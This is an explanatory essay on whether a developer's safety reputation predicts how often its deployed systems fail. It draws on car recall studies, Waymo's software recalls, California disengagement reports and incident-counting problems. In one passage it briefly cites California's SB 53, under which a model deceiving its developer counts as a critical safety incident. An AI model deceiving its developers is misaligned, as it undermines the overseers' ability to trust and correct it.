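# Does a developer's safety reputation predict how often its deployed systems fail?

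## What it means for reputation to predict failure

A company's safety reputation is what outsiders believe about how safe its products are, as shown in ratings, surveys and expert opinion. People act on the reputations of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A hospital choosing a model, or an insurer pricing a policy for one, would like to know how often each developer's deployed systems fail. Usually neither can find out, so they rely on what they have heard about the developer. This is sensible only if the systems of well-regarded developers fail less often, and nobody has a large dataset that would show whether this is true for frontier AI.

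Little public data exists on how much AI systems are used or how often they fail. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. On average, the companies earned 25% of the available points for usage data and 29% for impact, which covers who uses a model and in which products. None of them gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. Developers can collect full incident data on their own systems, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, but outsiders cannot analyse those data unless the company shares them.

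### Reputation, practices and record

People often confuse a company's safety reputation with its safety practices or its safety record. Its practices include how it tests a system before release, how it monitors the system afterwards, and who inside the company can stop a launch. Its record is the known failures of its deployed systems. A company with good practices can have a poor record because its customers use the system for difficult and dangerous work, while a careless company can have a clean record because hardly anyone has used its product yet. A company's reputation may reflect its practices, its record, or neither.

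A developer's safety reputation comes partly from its past failures, but also from published commitments, press coverage, marketing and the judgments of experts, including those who now grade AI developers on safety. Management scholars have not agreed on how these combine. Etter (2018), in *The Formation of Organizational Reputation*, describes a review of four decades of research that found six perspectives, each with its own assumptions about what reputation is and how it forms. Rhee and Valdez (2009) assume that a firm's reputation is distinct from the underlying reality, or only loosely coupled to it. Because this is a starting assumption and not a finding, it leaves open how loose the coupling is in any given industry.

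Reputation's predictive value is hard to test because reputation comes from a mixture of sources. Suppose that well-regarded companies have fewer failures next year. If their reputation came from having few failures last year, it tells an outsider who can already see that record nothing new. Reputation improves the prediction only where it carries information that the record lacks, for instance about practices that experts have seen up close. The record for frontier AI is so short that reputation has to rest largely on commitments, expert judgment and publicity.

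### From failures to reports

Here, an incident is an event in which a deployed system caused or nearly caused harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions in use and found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, includes near misses, while the OECD and the EU's AI Act count only actual harm. They also found no agreement on whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or many. Two honest counts of the same company's incidents can therefore differ a good deal.

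Even with a fixed definition, a count of incidents is not a measure of safety. Exposure is the amount of use in which incidents could have happened, such as miles driven or tasks run. The failure rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. The reporting rate is the share of incidents that someone notices and makes public. The three multiply:

reported incidents = exposure × failure rate × reporting rate

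*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that raw counts from AI incident databases combine the same three factors. A hypothetical pair of developers shows the effect this can have.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 100 million uses | 10 million uses |
| Failure rate | 2 per million uses | 5 per million uses |
| Incidents | 200 | 50 |
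| Reporting rate | 90% | 40% |
| Reported incidents | 180 | 20 |
| Reported incidents per million uses | 1.8 | 2.0 |

B's system fails two and a half times as often as A's, but a newspaper reader who sees 180 reports about A and 20 about B concludes that B is far safer. The last row is more worrying, because even someone who divides each company's reports by its exposure sees almost no difference. A reports a larger share of its failures, which hides most of its advantage. If B's reporting rate were 30% instead of 40%, B would show 1.5 reports per million uses and would again look safer than A.

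Gaps this large are realistic. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Graphite that ChatGPT had about 61 billion of the 76 billion web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026. If all six had the same failure and reporting rates, ChatGPT would still have about four times as many reported incidents as the other five combined. This is one outside estimate and excludes businesses that build a model into their own software, but no better figure is public.

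The clearest numbers on reporting rates come from workplaces. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* cites a study by Probst and colleagues that compared organisations by safety climate, meaning employees' shared view of how much their organisation values safety. In organisations with a poor climate, 81% of eligible injuries went unreported, compared with 47% in those with a good climate. If two such organisations had the same true injury rate, the one with the better climate would look worse because it would report almost three times as many injuries.

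AI incidents mostly become public through the press, which has its own biases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The reporting rate also changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention to AI brings in more reports, but individual failures attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. The paper's guess is that the second effect is much larger.

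Abraham and colleagues checked press-based counts against a more reliable source. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The researchers compared the monthly number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database with the monthly number of collisions in the state's files from January 2019 to February 2025, and found a correlation of 0.123. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation. Its square, called the explained variance, is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with the other accounts for.

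Here the squared correlation is about 0.015, so the press-based series accounted for roughly 1.5% of the month-to-month variation in reported collisions. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not improve the match much. A count compiled from the news can therefore be nearly useless as a stand-in for what it seems to measure. Because the comparison runs across months rather than companies, it does not show that press counts rank companies wrongly.

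### Three senses of "predict"

"Reputation predicts failure" can mean that the better-regarded of any two companies usually has the lower failure rate. It can also mean that when a developer's reputation falls one year, its systems fail more often the next. Or it can mean that reputation predicts the failure rate itself, for example 2 per million uses rather than 200.

Predicting one of these correctly doesn't guarantee predicting the others. The ranking of A above B could be correct whether their failure rates are 2 and 5 per million or 200 and 500. A buyer choosing between two developers may need only the ranking, but the insurer needs the rates themselves, because the premium depends on how many claims will come in. Forecasting change requires data on the same companies over several years, because comparing companies at a single date doesn't show what happens when one of them gets better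 or worse.

*The role of reputation in U.S. News & World Report's rankings* (Sehgal, 2010) compared reputation scores with objective measures of quality for the magazine's top 50 American hospitals in each of 12 specialties. The average squared rank correlation, which measures how much of the variance in one rank order is explained by the other, was 0.03. Among these hospitals, reputation was almost unrelated to measured quality, though it largely determined their places in the published ranking.

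In *Association of Rankings With Cardiovascular Outcomes at Top-Ranked Hospitals vs Nonranked Hospitals*, Wang, Wadhera and Bhatt (2018) compared the magazine's top 50 hospitals for heart care with about 3,500 hospitals outside the list. Within thirty days of a heart attack, 11.9% of patients at the top-ranked hospitals had died, compared with 13.2% elsewhere. For heart failure, the figures were 9.5% and 11.9%. Readmission rates were about equal after heart attacks but higher at the top-ranked hospitals after heart failure.

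The two results are consistent, because a ranking can separate a leading group from everyone else and still be close to worthless for ordering the members of that group. However, the magazine's overall ranking combines reputation with objective measures, and the objective part may account for some of the difference in deaths. The distinction between identifying a leading group and ordering its members still matters a great deal for AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and the usual question is which of them is safer. Sehgal found reputation weakest for that kind of comparison.

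### Why small counts mislead

Serious incidents are rare, and counts of rare events vary a lot by chance. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, their number in any period follows a Poisson distribution, and a rough 95% margin of error is twice the square root of the count. A count of 100 has a margin of about 20 either way, while a count of 4 has a margin of about 4, so it could easily have been 1 or 8. In the invented example, the 20 reports about Developer B have a margin of about 9, so B's reports per million uses could be between 1.1 and 2.9. That range includes every plausible value for A.

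Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, worked this out for the construction industry's standard statistic, injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours of work. One of their hypothetical companies has 7 such injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and another has 24 in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The second company's rate is a little over half the first's, but their 95% ranges overlap widely, at 0.69 to 2.95 for the first and 0.54 to 1.19 for the second. If both had the same true rate and 31 injuries between them, the first would have seven or more about one time in seven by chance alone.

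Hallowell and colleagues then used monthly records from ten real construction companies to test whether a company's past injury rate forecast its later one. It did so reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data, which is more than eight years, or about twice as long as ChatGPT has existed. The comparison with AI is not exact, because the margin of error depends on the number of incidents rather than months, and a chatbot with billions of sessions will accumulate minor failures quickly. But severe failures will hopefully stay rare for any single developer, so a few years of data on them may predict later ones poorly, as in construction.

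When failure counts are small, failure rates can be mostly noise, and even a reputation that tracked true safety perfectly would then correlate only weakly with them. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that reputation is uninformative unless the counts are large.

### Everyday failures and catastrophic ones

Severe incidents are scarce, but counting mild ones instead can mislead, because precautions against one kind may not prevent the other. The precautions that stop workers from slipping on a staircase, for example, do little to stop a refinery from exploding. The oil company BP relied on mild incidents in a similar way before March 2005, when explosions and fire at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. BP's personal injury rates had been improving, and the panel that investigated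 the company's safety management concluded, in a statement quoted by CBS News, that BP had mistaken this improvement for a sign that its refineries were keeping their hazardous processes under control. An advisory from the US Department of Energy (2007) also blamed the injury figures for a false sense of confidence.

Researchers disagree about how far this generalises. Hallowell and colleagues found no association between injury rates and deaths in their construction data. But SHP's *Safety Metrics* cites research on a very large dataset from American mines, in which ordinary injury statistics predicted later fatal events. The ten construction companies in Hallowell's data may have had too few deaths to show a link. The link may also depend on whether the same hazards cause both minor injuries and deaths. A rock fall in a mine can bruise a miner or kill one, whereas a refinery's minor injuries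 and its explosions have mostly separate causes.

Frequent small failures in AI systems probably help predict some severe failures but not others. A coding agent that deletes the wrong file and one that deletes a company's whole database may differ only in luck, so frequent small errors could help predict larger ones. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, has little to do with how often the model gives bad advice, and a developer's security practices are a better guide to that risk. The law is beginning to require reports, mainly of severe failures. California's SB 53, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore have no incidents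 to report under that law even if its system fails users every day.

### Where evidence can come from

A direct test would need many companies, a measure of each one's reputation taken beforehand, and a later count of incidents with known exposure and similar reporting rates. Frontier AI has too few companies and almost none of the other data. Other industries have some of it. There are many car makers, with long-standing reputations and official records of recalls. Self-driving companies are more like AI developers, and in California they must disclose both collisions and mileage. Research on workplaces, and on industries with inspectors and official accident files, can show whether anything outsiders can observe about an organisation predicts its later accidents. Individual disasters show how an organisation with a good reputation can come to have a bad record. AI incident records, and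 ratings and tests of AI developers, bear on the question most directly but have the weakest data.

None of this automatically carries over to AI. A car model stays in production for years, while a frontier developer may replace its main product within months, so a reputation earned on one system may describe the next one badly. Deciding how much weight to give a reputation beside a company's own record requires an estimate of how well reputation predicts failure, and that estimate has to come largely from outside AI.

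## Car recalls compared with makers' reputations

Cars offer a fairly direct test of whether reputation predicts failure. Dozens of companies have sold them in the United States for decades, consumers have rated those companies every year, and a federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has recorded every recall since 1966. A recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect, along with a remedy, which may be a software update. Management scholars have used these records to test whether well-regarded makers issue fewer recalls. They had good reasons to expect either answer before looking at the data.

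### Why a good name could help or hurt

The simplest reason to expect fewer defects from a well-regarded company is that it has more to lose from them. Rhee (2009), in *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?*, adds that managers judge their products partly against the company's own past, so a fault rate that would seem normal at a mediocre maker looks like a decline at a good one. A good reputation also tends to come with spare time and money for engineers to try new methods, and it helps a company attract skilled staff, investors and better suppliers.

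The opposing arguments are mostly about complacency. A company that succeeds with one way of working repeats it, gets better at it, and becomes less willing to try alternatives, including ones that would catch more defects. Organisation theorists call this a competency trap. Praise from customers strengthens it, because managers take high ratings as proof that their routines work.

People also tend to credit successes to their own skill and blame failures on circumstances. Rhee argues that this bias is strongest in companies with a good reputation to protect, where managers can dismiss a defect as bad luck. Managers at a company that customers already distrust cannot use that excuse as easily. They can also see that their rivals are doing better, so they have a reason to look for the cause.

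Both sets of pressures can act on the same company, and their balance may change with its reputation. If the fear of losing a good name grows quickly only near the top of the scale, and the pressure to catch up grows quickly only near the bottom, makers at both ends have strong reasons to prevent defects and those in the middle have weak ones. Defects would then rise and fall as reputation improves, forming an upside-down U. If both pressures instead level off before the ends, makers in the middle feel a good deal of each and should have the fewest defects. Rhee listed all four possibilities (a rising line, a falling line, a hump and a dip) as hypotheses, so theory alone rules out very little.

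These arguments treat reputation as a cause of care or carelessness, but reputation doesn't have to be a cause to be useful for forecasting. If careful companies earn good reputations and stay careful, reputation will predict defects without influencing them.

### Forty-six car makers, 1975 to 1999

Rhee counted the recalls of 46 makers, 15 American and 31 foreign, treating brands such as Buick and Chevrolet as separate makers even though General Motors owned both. The 46 makers had 1,853 recalls between 1975 and 1999, an average of 2.26 per maker per year. Of these recalls, 1,000 were severe, meaning NHTSA rated the defect a significant hazard.

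The reputation scores came from *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine whose publisher surveys car owners every year about problems with their cars. For each maker, Rhee averaged the problem scores of all its models over the most recent three years of ownership, then averaged the results over the previous five years. The best maker in any year scored 1 and the worst scored 0. This measures past faults as much as consumers' beliefs, although all 19 people with industry experience whom Rhee consulted named past ratings as a key part of how consumers see a maker's quality. If anything, using these scores favours reputation as a predictor, because a score based on owners' experience should be more accurate than one based on publicity.

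Makers with better reputations tended to have fewer recalls. The correlation between reputation and the number of recalls in a year was −0.28, and for severe recalls it was −0.22. Reputation therefore explained about 8% of the variance in yearly recalls and about 5% for severe recalls.

Even this weak relation comes mostly from a difference between two groups. American makers had worse reputations than foreign ones (the correlation between being American and reputation was −0.42) and many more recalls (0.61). Those published figures are enough to work out the correlation that remains after allowing for nationality, which statisticians call a partial correlation:

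(−0.28 + 0.42 × 0.61) ÷ √((1 − 0.42²) × (1 − 0.61²)) ≈ −0.03

Severe recalls had a correlation of 0.46 with a maker's being American, and the same calculation for them also gives −0.03. A buyer who knew whether a maker was American would have learned almost nothing more about its number of recalls from its reputation.

The reputations could still be accurate, because American makers may have built worse cars. But American makers also sold a wider range of models, and a company with more designs has more that can go wrong. Either way, reputation separated two groups but hardly ranked the makers within them, which is close to what researchers found for American hospitals.

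Rhee then tested whether reputation improves a forecast that already uses the maker's record. The model predicted each year's recalls from the previous year's recalls, market share, the range of models and engines, the maker's age and nationality, the strength of competition, the president in office and the passage of time. Adding reputation as a linear effect made no detectable difference. Rhee's coefficients imply that a maker with the best reputation would have 0.93 times the expected recalls of an otherwise similar maker with the worst (95% range 0.63 to 1.39). For severe recalls, the ratio was 1.00 (95% range 0.62 to 1.61).

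These ranges are wide enough to be consistent with no effect, or with the best-regarded maker having a third fewer recalls than the worst-regarded maker with a similar record. They make it unlikely that the best-regarded maker has half as many.

When Rhee added the square of reputation to the model, the resulting curve fitted the data better than a straight line. Expected recalls rose with reputation to a peak near the middle of the scale, then fell. The table shows expected recalls as a multiple of the worst-regarded maker's, with everything else in the model equal. Rhee published the three middle figures for severe recalls, and the others follow from the same model. A standard deviation measures how far makers typically were from the average.

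| Reputation score | Severe recalls | All recalls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (worst-regarded maker) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.22 (one standard deviation below average) | 1.42 | 1.23 |
| 0.49 (average) | 1.64 | 1.33 |
| 0.76 (one standard deviation above average) | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| 1 (best-regarded maker) | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Severe recalls were most common among makers with middling reputations, which had about 15% more than makers one standard deviation below them in reputation and 20% more than makers one standard deviation above. In 1999, Chevrolet was close to the lower position, Saab to the middle and Toyota to the higher.

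The hump still appeared in several checks, including longer time lags and the removal of cases in which a maker had no recalls the year before. But it comes from one industry in one period. The values at the two ends are also less reliable than those in the middle, because fewer makers were there and a curve of this type has to be symmetrical around its peak. Rhee attributes the hump to the pressures described above, but had no data on what managers at each company were aiming for, and concedes that the explanation may be "quite speculative".

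If the hump is real, recalls increase with reputation in the lower half of the scale and decrease with it in the upper half. Someone choosing between an average maker and the best one would then do well to follow reputation, but someone choosing between the worst and an average one would do better to ignore it. Ranking all 46 makers by reputation would be little help in predicting which have more recalls.

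Rhee also found no significant link between changes in a maker's reputation and later changes in its recalls. Reputations changed slowly, though, so there was little variation to test.

A car maker's reputation did not always match its recall record. In 1999, Lexus had the highest reputation score and Hyundai the lowest, but both had the same number of recalls. Over the whole period, however, Hyundai had 20 recalls and Lexus had 9.

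These counts are not failure rates, because Rhee did not divide recalls by cars sold, although the statistical model did account for market share. Saab had 45 recalls over the period, while Toyota had 30 despite selling far more cars. It isn't obvious what recalls should be divided by. A design fault leads to one recall whether the maker has sold a thousand of the cars or a million, so the number of different car models may matter more than the number of cars sold. But people are more likely to notice a fault when more of the cars are on the road.

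The makers' reputations are also for general quality rather than safety. A car can start every morning for ten years and still have a fuel tank that catches fire in a collision. Owners mostly complain about everyday faults, which may have little to do with the rarer defects that injure people.

Rhee warns against applying the recall results to industries where errors depend on ability more than on motivation. Rhee interviewed 12 senior managers at Buick, Ford, Hyundai and Toyota, and those in research and quality control said that nearly all makers have the money and skill to prevent recalls. A Toyota manager said that recalls "arise from carelessness or inappropriate resource allocation". Ability matters more for frontier AI developers, because nobody knows how to prevent some failures of their systems, and a good reputation might help them by attracting better researchers.

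### What follows a recall

Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, studied American car recalls over the same 25 years and found that highly regarded makers suffered a heavier market penalty after a recall than others. One explanation is that customers expect more of these makers, so a defect disappoints them more. The penalty was milder for makers with few equally well-regarded rivals that customers could switch to, and for specialists with a clear product identity, and only severe recalls hurt sales.

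A heavier penalty gives a reputable maker more reason to prevent defects, but also more reason to keep quiet about them. In Rhee's later study, reputation had no detectable linear effect on recalls, so the incentive to prevent defects does not seem to have had much effect, perhaps because complacency offset it.

A recall can also change how safe a company's later products are, by making managers look for the underlying cause. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, tested this on 27 car brands from 1995 to 2011. They measured the size of a brand's recalls each year as the number of cars recalled divided by the number sold the year before. They measured reliability using the research firm J.D. Power's survey of problems that owners report in the first 90 days, and harm as the number of injuries caused by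 vehicle faults per million cars sold.

The researchers then compared year-to-year changes. When a brand's recalls grew in one year, its new cars tended to have fewer problems the next year, and recalls and injuries involving its cars tended to fall the year after that. The reliability figures covered all of a brand's new models, including those it had not recalled, so the researchers concluded that companies had learned more than how to repair the faulty cars.

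The improvement was small, however, even after a large increase in recall size. One standard deviation equals four extra recalled cars for every car sold the year before. After an increase of that size, a brand with average quality ratings had about 4 fewer injuries per million cars, from an average of about 70, and 0.27 fewer recalls a year, from an average of about 7.

Larger recalls came before clear gains in reliability at brands that the public rated poorly, but the researchers could not distinguish the gain at highly rated brands from zero. The ratings came from an annual survey in which more than 20,000 people scored the overall quality of brands from 0 to 10. This result supports the complacency argument, although the practical difference was again small. After a one-standard-deviation increase in recall size, brands near the bottom quarter of the ratings had about 0.8 fewer problems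 per hundred cars, and brands near the top quarter had 0.3 fewer.

The same data allow a more direct test of whether reputation predicts failure, though that was not the purpose of the research. The ratings come from a survey of people's opinions of each brand, so they are a purer measure of reputation than Rhee's, and the injury figures are a real failure rate, measured per car sold. The ratings had a correlation of 0.32 with early reliability, 0.03 with the number of recalls and −0.07 with the injury rate.

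Public opinion was thus moderately related to minor faults and almost unrelated to recalls or injuries. Two things weaken this result. Injuries from vehicle faults are rare and their rate varies widely from year to year, which would hide a real relation. The published standard deviation of the quality ratings, 4.3 on a ten-point scale, is also implausibly large for survey averages, so the researchers may have handled them oddly.

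### What a recall reveals

For a recall to happen, someone has to find a defect, and the maker has to admit, willingly or under pressure, that it is a matter of safety. The number of recalls therefore depends on three things, much as the number of reported incidents does:

recalls = safety defects × share found × share of those found that lead to a recall

A carmaker can have few recalls because its cars are good, because its engineers don't look very hard for defects, or because its lawyers argue with the regulator. A recall is therefore evidence of a defect in the car, but it is often also a sign that the company looks for defects and is willing to fix them.

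In Kalaignanam and colleagues' data, the correlation between a brand's number of recalls and its rate of injuries from vehicle faults was 0.00. A perfect correlation was unlikely because one is a count and the other a rate, but the two should have risen together at least a little if recalls mainly reflected how dangerous a brand's cars were.

Some of the variation in recalls probably reflects how hard companies search for defects. In Rhee's model, each extra recall in one year was associated with about 9% more recalls the next year. Rhee suggests that detecting one error leads companies to detect others. The association did not hold reliably for severe recalls.

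The regulator's behaviour also affects the count. Rhee included the president in office in the model because earlier research had found that federal control over car quality tended to tighten under Democrats and loosen under Republicans. With everything else in the model equal, makers had 77% fewer severe recalls a year under George H. W. Bush than under Bill Clinton. Cars cannot have become more than four times as dangerous when the president changed, and the total number of recalls did not differ reliably between the two presidencies, so the regulator may have graded defects differently. Party alone does not explain the difference, because the Reagan years did not differ reliably from the Clinton years.

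Fear of lawsuits can make carmakers more or less willing to issue recalls. Kalaignanam and colleagues expect makers to recall cars soon after injuries to avoid fines and litigation. But a recall is a public admission that injured customers may try to use in court. A Ford manager told Rhee that when the company fought a recall in court, it was because "we do not admit our mistakes". Kalaignanam and colleagues also quote a 1983 newspaper report that General Motors was trying to avoid a recall by persuading the government that it isn't dangerous if a rear wheel and axle fall off. A change in liability law could therefore raise or lower the number of recalls even if the cars stayed the same.

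A low number of recalls is hard to interpret when a carmaker has a good reputation, because such companies lose the most by announcing a defect. The fall in recalls at the top of Rhee's curve could reflect better cars, greater reluctance to announce defects, or both.

### Waymo's software recalls

Self-driving car recalls are a closer comparison for AI failures, because the defect is in software that makes decisions. Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American cities. It owns all the vehicles, so it can carry out a recall by installing an update or restricting where the cars drive, without letters to owners or visits to dealers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* counted the December 2025 recall as the company's fourth in two years. Waymo has issued at least four more since.

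| Problem | First known event | Recall reported | Days between | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 79 | 3,067 |
| Driving into flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 11 | 3,791 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 62 | 3,871 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | 20 November 2026 | up to 50 | 4,488 |

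A software update caused the school-bus problem. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's software already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and it had caused no known problems of this kind. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a version released in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The software's record before the update was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave afterwards.

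Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of the fault on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all its cars between 5 and 17 November. Its Safety Board did not decide on a recall until 2 December, after considering how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. Waymo filed the report more than three weeks after finishing the repair. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

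Waymo was also under pressure by then. Michigan Public (2025) reported that NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, after a media report about a Waymo car that failed to stay stopped for a school bus. NHTSA asked for information on any alleged case of a Waymo car passing a bus that was loading or unloading children, or preparing to. BGR reported that the agency had published a November 2025 letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, listing 19 instances. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quoted a complaint that the company's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". The recall report does not mention the federal investigation, and it does not show whether Waymo would have issued a recall if nobody had complained.

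Waymo's recall over flooded roads followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an unoccupied car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo restricted driving that same day at times and places with a high risk of flooding, and decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA (2026) dated the company's notification to 1 May. The formal report followed on 6 May, when Waymo was still developing a final remedy.

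Waymo recalled its fleet after a dozen citations in one case and after an incident on one flooded road in the other. A company with the same software that waited for a dozen flooded cars, or for an injury, would have had fewer recalls. Recall counts could rank self-driving companies by safety only if all of them found faults equally well and used roughly the same threshold for a recall.

The number of vehicles recalled is not a good measure of severity either. In each of these two reports, Waymo said that 100% of the affected vehicles had the defect, because they ran the same software or followed the same rules about where they could drive. A trivial fault and a deadly one would both lead to a recall of several thousand vehicles. The measure of recall size that Kalaignanam and colleagues used for ordinary cars would therefore be unreliable for Waymo's cars, and for an AI model whose users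 all get the same version.

Waymo's freeway recalls are a small test of whether recalls lead to better performance. In six events on 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of events, and its Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall. NHTSA (2026) dated the company's notification to 12 June. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the cars on 29 June.

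The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. On 10 November, another Waymo car drove onto a freeway shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo later suspended freeway trips in the rest of the country. Before the ban, it had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

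Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for places where people direct traffic by hand. According to Rivers, each appears to cover the entire fleet. Waymo had corrected the hand-signal problem before filing, but its only remedy so far for closed lanes is to keep the cars off freeways.

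Car makers' products improved slightly on average after large recalls, but Waymo's June update clearly did not solve the problem it was meant to fix. The company reported 13 entries into construction zones from April and May, and 11 closed-lane incidents in six weeks of autumn. It is harder to tell whether the rate fell, because the fleet grew by about a sixth between the two recalls and the number of freeway miles driven in each period may have changed by much more.

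The recalls do not contradict Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. They show which kinds of mistake the company has admitted, while a crash rate measures how often mistakes of any kind cause harm.

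## Disengagement reports from self-driving tests

Before self-driving companies carried passengers, outsiders had few crashes or recalls to judge them by. Many relied on disengagements, moments in a road test when the automated system switches off or the human driver takes over. Companies had to report these to California, and journalists used the reports to rank developers each year.

### What companies had to report

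From 2014, every company with a permit to test self-driving cars on California's public roads had to report its disengagements and mileage each year to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defines a disengagement as switching off autonomous mode because the technology has failed or because safety requires the test driver to take control immediately. For each disengagement, the company had to report the type of road, who or what initiated it, and the cause in plain language.

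Companies had to judge for themselves what safety required. A test driver who brakes when a cyclist wobbles may have prevented a collision or interrupted a car that was about to slow down anyway. The Robot Report noted in 2024 that each company decided what a disengagement was, and according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), some left out takeovers they thought unnecessary. Even the California DMV has been inconsistent. Its *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules that replaced these reports, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the text of the old rule is much narrower.

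The written explanations rarely made clear what had happened. In *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ward (2024) found only 312 distinct descriptions among the 6,584 disengagements reported for 2023, because each company mostly reused its own templates.

### How the count became a ranking

Dividing test miles by disengagements gives miles per disengagement, which seems to show how good a system is. Claims Journal (2020) called California's figures the American public's only standardised measure of the technology. Trade journalists and enthusiasts ranked companies by these figures, and some companies advertised their own. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) mentions a blog post in which Waymo announced an improvement from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement.

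*Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) ranks companies by miles driven per disengagement in 2020. Waymo came first at 29,945 miles, and the parts maker Valeo came last at about half a mile. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, came second at 28,520 miles, with 27 disengagements in 770,049 miles. Its figure rose to roughly 40,000 miles in 2021. In 2022 it ranked first, with nine disengagements in more than 863,000 miles, or nearly 96,000 miles per disengagement. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian.

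The latest figures cover December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives the state's numbers for Waymo, Amazon's Zoox, and Nuro, which supplies the technology for Uber's planned robotaxis.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
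| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, used these numbers to argue that Nuro's cars were not ready to carry passengers.

Chance cannot explain gaps this large. Zoox's count of 20 has a margin of error of about 9, and even 29 disengagements would have left it above 40,000 miles per disengagement. But the numbers are strange if they measure safety, because they imply that Zoox's system was three times as reliable as Waymo's, and that Waymo's was a good deal worse in 2025 than in 2020, although by 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The California DMV warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

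### Disengagements and crashes

If the ranking measured safety, companies with fewer disengagements per mile would also have fewer crashes per mile. Nobody seems to have published a correlation between the two rates across companies, but two studies contain enough figures for a rough one. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) counts disengagements at four companies over two years. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) covers 168 Californian crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car was driving itself just before the collision or just before a disengagement that preceded it.

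| Company | Disengagements per million miles, December 2017 to November 2019 | Crashes, 2015 to 2019 | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 83 | 63 | 15 |
| Cruise | 120 | 95 | 67 |
| Pony.ai | 225 | 2 | 10 |
| Zoox | 593 | 4 | 40 |

The rank correlation between the two rates is zero. Adding Apple, Lyft and WeRide, using the 2019 disengagement figures Crowe lists, changes it to −0.07. But five of the seven companies had four crashes or fewer, so their order is mostly noise.

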